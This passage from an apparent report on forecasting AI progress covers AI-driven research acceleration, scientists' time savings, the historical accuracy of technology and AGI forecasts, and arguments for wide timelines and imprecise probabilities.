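Anthropic's research had not sped up in proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled does not contradict this, because it compares progress with a year earlier and includes the effect of extra computing and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the tasks AI does best. Progress in choosing research directions could be slower.

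### What scientists do with the time they save

Scientists in other fields use AI too, and many of their experiments need laboratories as well as chips. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Saving that much time in a 45-hour week would let them do about 18% more work.

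Not all of the extra work has led to results. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, later stages hold research back. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory.

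If experiments still take as long, AI can speed up a project only so much. Suppose a scientist spends 40 days on reading, analysis and writing and 60 days on experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 64 days instead of 100. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the project would be only 1.7 times as fast, because the experiments would still take 60 days. Drug development has a similar limit. In the records of McNamee and colleagues, about 28 of the 36 years before approval came before the first clinical trial. If AI made that part ten times faster, the total would fall to about 11 years, most of it spent on trials.

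Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT also used it mainly for desk work. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory and can have a computer check their proofs, which may be why AI began to affect open problems so much sooner in mathematics.

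### Which inputs the new evidence narrows

The 2026 evidence mainly narrows the range of values for inputs that describe the present. Forecasters can no longer plausibly assume that AI does almost none of a leading company's research, and the surveys of scientists make it hard to defend a model in which AI speeds up laboratory science as much as software. Forecasters can also put rough limits on how much faster AI research has become.

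The evidence on how labour converts into progress is much weaker. AI Futures Project estimated in November that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in April, then extending that relationship between productivity and progress to researchers who work 100 times as fast gives progress about six times as fast. If AI only doubled their productivity, as Kokotajlo estimated in August, the same calculation gives about 34 times. A twofold difference in the estimate of today's productivity therefore changes the estimate for full automation more than fivefold.

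None of these measurements determines λ/β either. To estimate it, a forecaster would need to know how much AI research effort had grown, how much of the resulting progress came from that effort rather than from extra computing, and whether improvements were getting harder to find. A few months of faster progress could occur with a ratio above or below 1, because adding AI labour speeds up research at first in both cases. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. It recommends collecting better indicators, since the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

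Access to a company's records does not fully solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Other forecasters cannot easily assess the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

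## How accurate have such forecasts been, and how uncertain should new ones be?

Nobody can yet score most current forecasts of human-level AI, because their dates are in the future. But the dates of some older forecasts have passed, and researchers have also scored forecasts of weapons, energy technology and AI test results.

### Old dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 include a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year to compare them. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. When people gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

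The predicted dates for AI differed widely, often by 50 years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whichever decade they were made in. One popular explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to be embarrassed if it proves wrong. Another is that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions and found only 12 within five years of the predictor's expected death.

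Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and these also clustered at around 20 years. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which limited the failures to predictions of fairly short waits. The cluster does suggest that many people chose their dates by habit, though someone who says "20 years" out of habit will still be right if AI arrives 20 years later.

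Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for its claim that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this claim to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that explanation. They had apparently misread a column about how each person reached a prediction as showing whether that person was an expert. As a result, five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession.

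| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The differences don't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

### Forecasts of other technologies

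*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast made in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts were allowed a larger error. A 20-year forecast could be six years out and still count as a success. On this record, someone who expects a technology in 20 years and gives a range of 14 to 26 years would be right about one time in seven. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so the planning fallacy may matter less when people forecast a whole technology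 than when they forecast their own projects.

A study of military technology seems far more encouraging. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast scored 1 if any country had a tested system, someone offered one for sale, or an army was using one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

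The two results are compatible because the studies scored forecasts differently. Suppose somebody forecast in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give this full marks. If the forecaster had instead named 2020 as the year of arrival, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, because the weapon came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of about seven. The military forecasts therefore show that people can often foresee which technologies will exist, but provide little evidence about whether people can predict when they will arrive. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts, removed caveats such as "if research goes well", and published two years before the forecasts fell due. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

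Forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to arrive by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright suggests that steady improvements in the power and cost of computers were already visible in 1967.

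### How little the old forecasts can teach

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far the organisation could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked at the studies above, among others, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who was right half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

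Even a precise forecast with a stated probability may show little skill if the question was easy. To judge skill, a researcher needs a baseline, such as an ordinary educated person's guess at the time or a straight line extended from past data. Most studies have none. Forecasters also often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check their answers.

Muehlhauser commissioned the team behind the Fye study to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from too. He considered Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasts better designed, but few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. In Tetlock's results, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts of three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from usual descriptions of the finding.

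### Forecasts that were too slow

A newer tournament avoids several of these problems. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. By September 2025, 38 had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced much faster than either group expected.

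| AI result | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

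One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But all four results occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts put the chance of that at about 1 in 30,000 if the results were independent. They weren't, since the same advances in AI helped with all of them, but even if they could only occur together, the chance would be at most 2.3%.

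The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so simply moving every forecast date earlier would be a mistake. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised experts again in 2026. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by certain years. The median answers in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI's model solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

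The experts' near-term forecasts were close to what the historical record of conjectures implies if AI gives no help. With six Millennium problems open and a half-life of 117 years, the chance that somebody would solve at least one was about 8% by the end of 2027 and 17% by the end of 2030. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities cited how slowly the Millennium problems have been solved. The inside view gave the better forecast in this case. Experts who gave high probabilities more often took that view, citing AI's recent results in mathematics competitions and a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

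Some of the low answers may reflect the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Several experts thought this made the early dates almost impossible. The exact question also matters for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), where 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently and for the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

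### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
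| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure.

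People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament similarly found no consistent link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose date for AGI to believe.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes forecasts for the following year and later grades them itself. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

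The *AI 2027* team also graded its own forecasts and found that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace, though results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. AI's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

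The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing, which grew roughly as expected. They preferred the lower range because they considered computing less important to the pace of AI. One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up research. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this grade was low mostly because the estimate of the speed-up's absolute level was lower, not because the speed-up grew more slowly.

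Forecasters rarely publish so many checkable numbers and then report their own misses. But the grades cover only the scenario's first months, before AI takes over research, so they don't test its most important claims.

### Do data beat judgement?

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extrapolating trends, were the most accurate at predicting when an event would happen. Forecasts that relied on experts predicted the largest number of events that eventually happened. This suggests asking experts whether a technology is possible and using data to estimate when it will arrive.

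An earlier study by Carie Mullins for the US Defense Department also found that forecasts based on trends predicted timing more accurately than those based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins was one of Fye's co-authors, so the two findings are not independent. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise concluded that models were better than expert judgement, but they used case studies of only five famous statements about AI.

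The 2022 tournament is a fairer comparison because people and simple rules answered the same questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Those questions are a poor test of how well a trend predicts a breakthrough.

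The other studies did not assign methods to questions at random. People tend to extrapolate when they have a long series of measurements, and technologies with such a series may be easier to forecast by any method. That could also explain why forecasts about computers did well.

Forecasters also have to decide which data to use. Experts who relied on the record of the Millennium problems used data from a period when AI could not help. Cotra made the opposite mistake when she judged that algorithms would improve more slowly than her data showed, and they improved faster than she expected. These two cases suggest, but do not establish, that a recent trend in the quantity being forecast deserves more weight than a hunch, and that an old record deserves less weight once the way people do the research has changed.

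Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", steady work whose pace people can extrapolate, and "insight", which requires unexpected ideas. Forecasters can use trends in computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if getting there is mostly grind. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not about to be solved because it had been open for so long. It stayed open for another 14 years, until Alpöge and Claude solved it after months of repeated work. AI may be turning some problems that needed insight into grind, which would make trends more useful for predicting when they will be solved, but no study has tested this.

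### The case for a wide distribution

With so little evidence of accuracy, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should give substantial probability to both early and late dates. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong, without good reason to think their own judgement is better.

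Many of those experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. The essay cites Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

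If disagreement between experts accounts for half the variance of their combined forecast, as Murphy and colleagues found on their panel, the combined forecast has about twice the variance of a typical expert's. Taking other experts' forecasts into account might therefore widen a forecast by about 40%, since width grows with the square root of variance.

A wider forecast is worse if the forecaster really does know more, because it takes probability away from the right answer. But raising a very low probability often does little harm. Suppose a forecaster had given the Olympiad gold a 20% chance instead of 2.3%, and the penalty was the square of the error. The penalty would be 0.04 higher if the event didn't happen and 0.31 lower if it did, so 20% would be the better forecast if the true chance was above about 11%.

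Ord also argues that the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world. The dispute over METR's evidence from Anthropic in November 2026 is consistent with this, because some forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to the evidence but the disagreement continued.

### Which dates to prepare for

A wide distribution doesn't determine how people should divide their effort. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book might need five years to have an effect, but if there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, it keeps 80% of its expected value. New research fields and organisations can also grow for decades, so their value may be much greater if AI arrives late.

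Some readers accept the wide distribution but argue that most people in the field should still concentrate on early dates. Each person's work could matter more if AI arrives soon, because few people will have worked on the problem and there will be no time to correct mistakes. If it arrives late, many more people will have time to help, and they will know more about the systems involved. Much of the work aimed at early dates would also remain useful even then.

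If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, later arrival is four times as likely. An hour of work on early arrival then has the higher expected value only if it would do more than four times as much good if AI comes early as an hour of work on later arrival would do if AI comes later. With a 10% chance, it would have to do more than nine times as much. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it should fall as more people prepare for early arrival, because they will do the most valuable work first. The argument for working on early arrival is therefore strongest for governments that have barely started. It is weaker for a community that already spends most of its effort on the next few years, especially since projects that need a decade to grow have to start early. Planning for early arrival can also do harm if companies use it to justify building AI faster.

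### Giving a range of probabilities

Even a very wide distribution gives one exact probability for each date. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is too precise when the evidence is weak, and propose imprecise probabilities. A forecaster might put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9% rather than at 4%. Davidson's calendar-year model gives this range for first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100. The forecaster treats every number in the range as reasonable and updates each one as evidence arrives.

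The best argument for giving a range is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone might give a 50% chance to heads on a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and also to one player beating another when they have heard of neither. The two estimates look the same, but a range can show that only the first is based on evidence.

Reporting a range can also show whether a decision depends on the guess. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $100 million if AGI arrives by 2036. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 1%, so it is worth buying throughout the range from 1.5% to 8.9%. If the precaution costs $5 million, the chance has to be above 5%, and the range includes numbers on both sides of that. A forecaster who reported only 4% would have hidden that the second decision depends on an arbitrary choice.

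Critics reply that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, since Davidson could have stopped at 1/50 instead of 1/100. The range may also narrow slowly. First-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 differ tenfold, and after 64 years of failure the annual chances they imply still differ by a factor of 6.5.

A deeper objection is that a range can allow people to turn down a certain gain. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event between 20% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the person may refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee a profit of $5. Someone using a single probability, whatever it was, would find at least one of the bets worth taking.

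Defenders answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together and accept the pair. This answer works when people can see all their choices in advance, but funders and governments usually have to decide on one project at a time. They could still ask for a range of probabilities to find out which decisions depend on guesswork, and then choose a single probability for those decisions.
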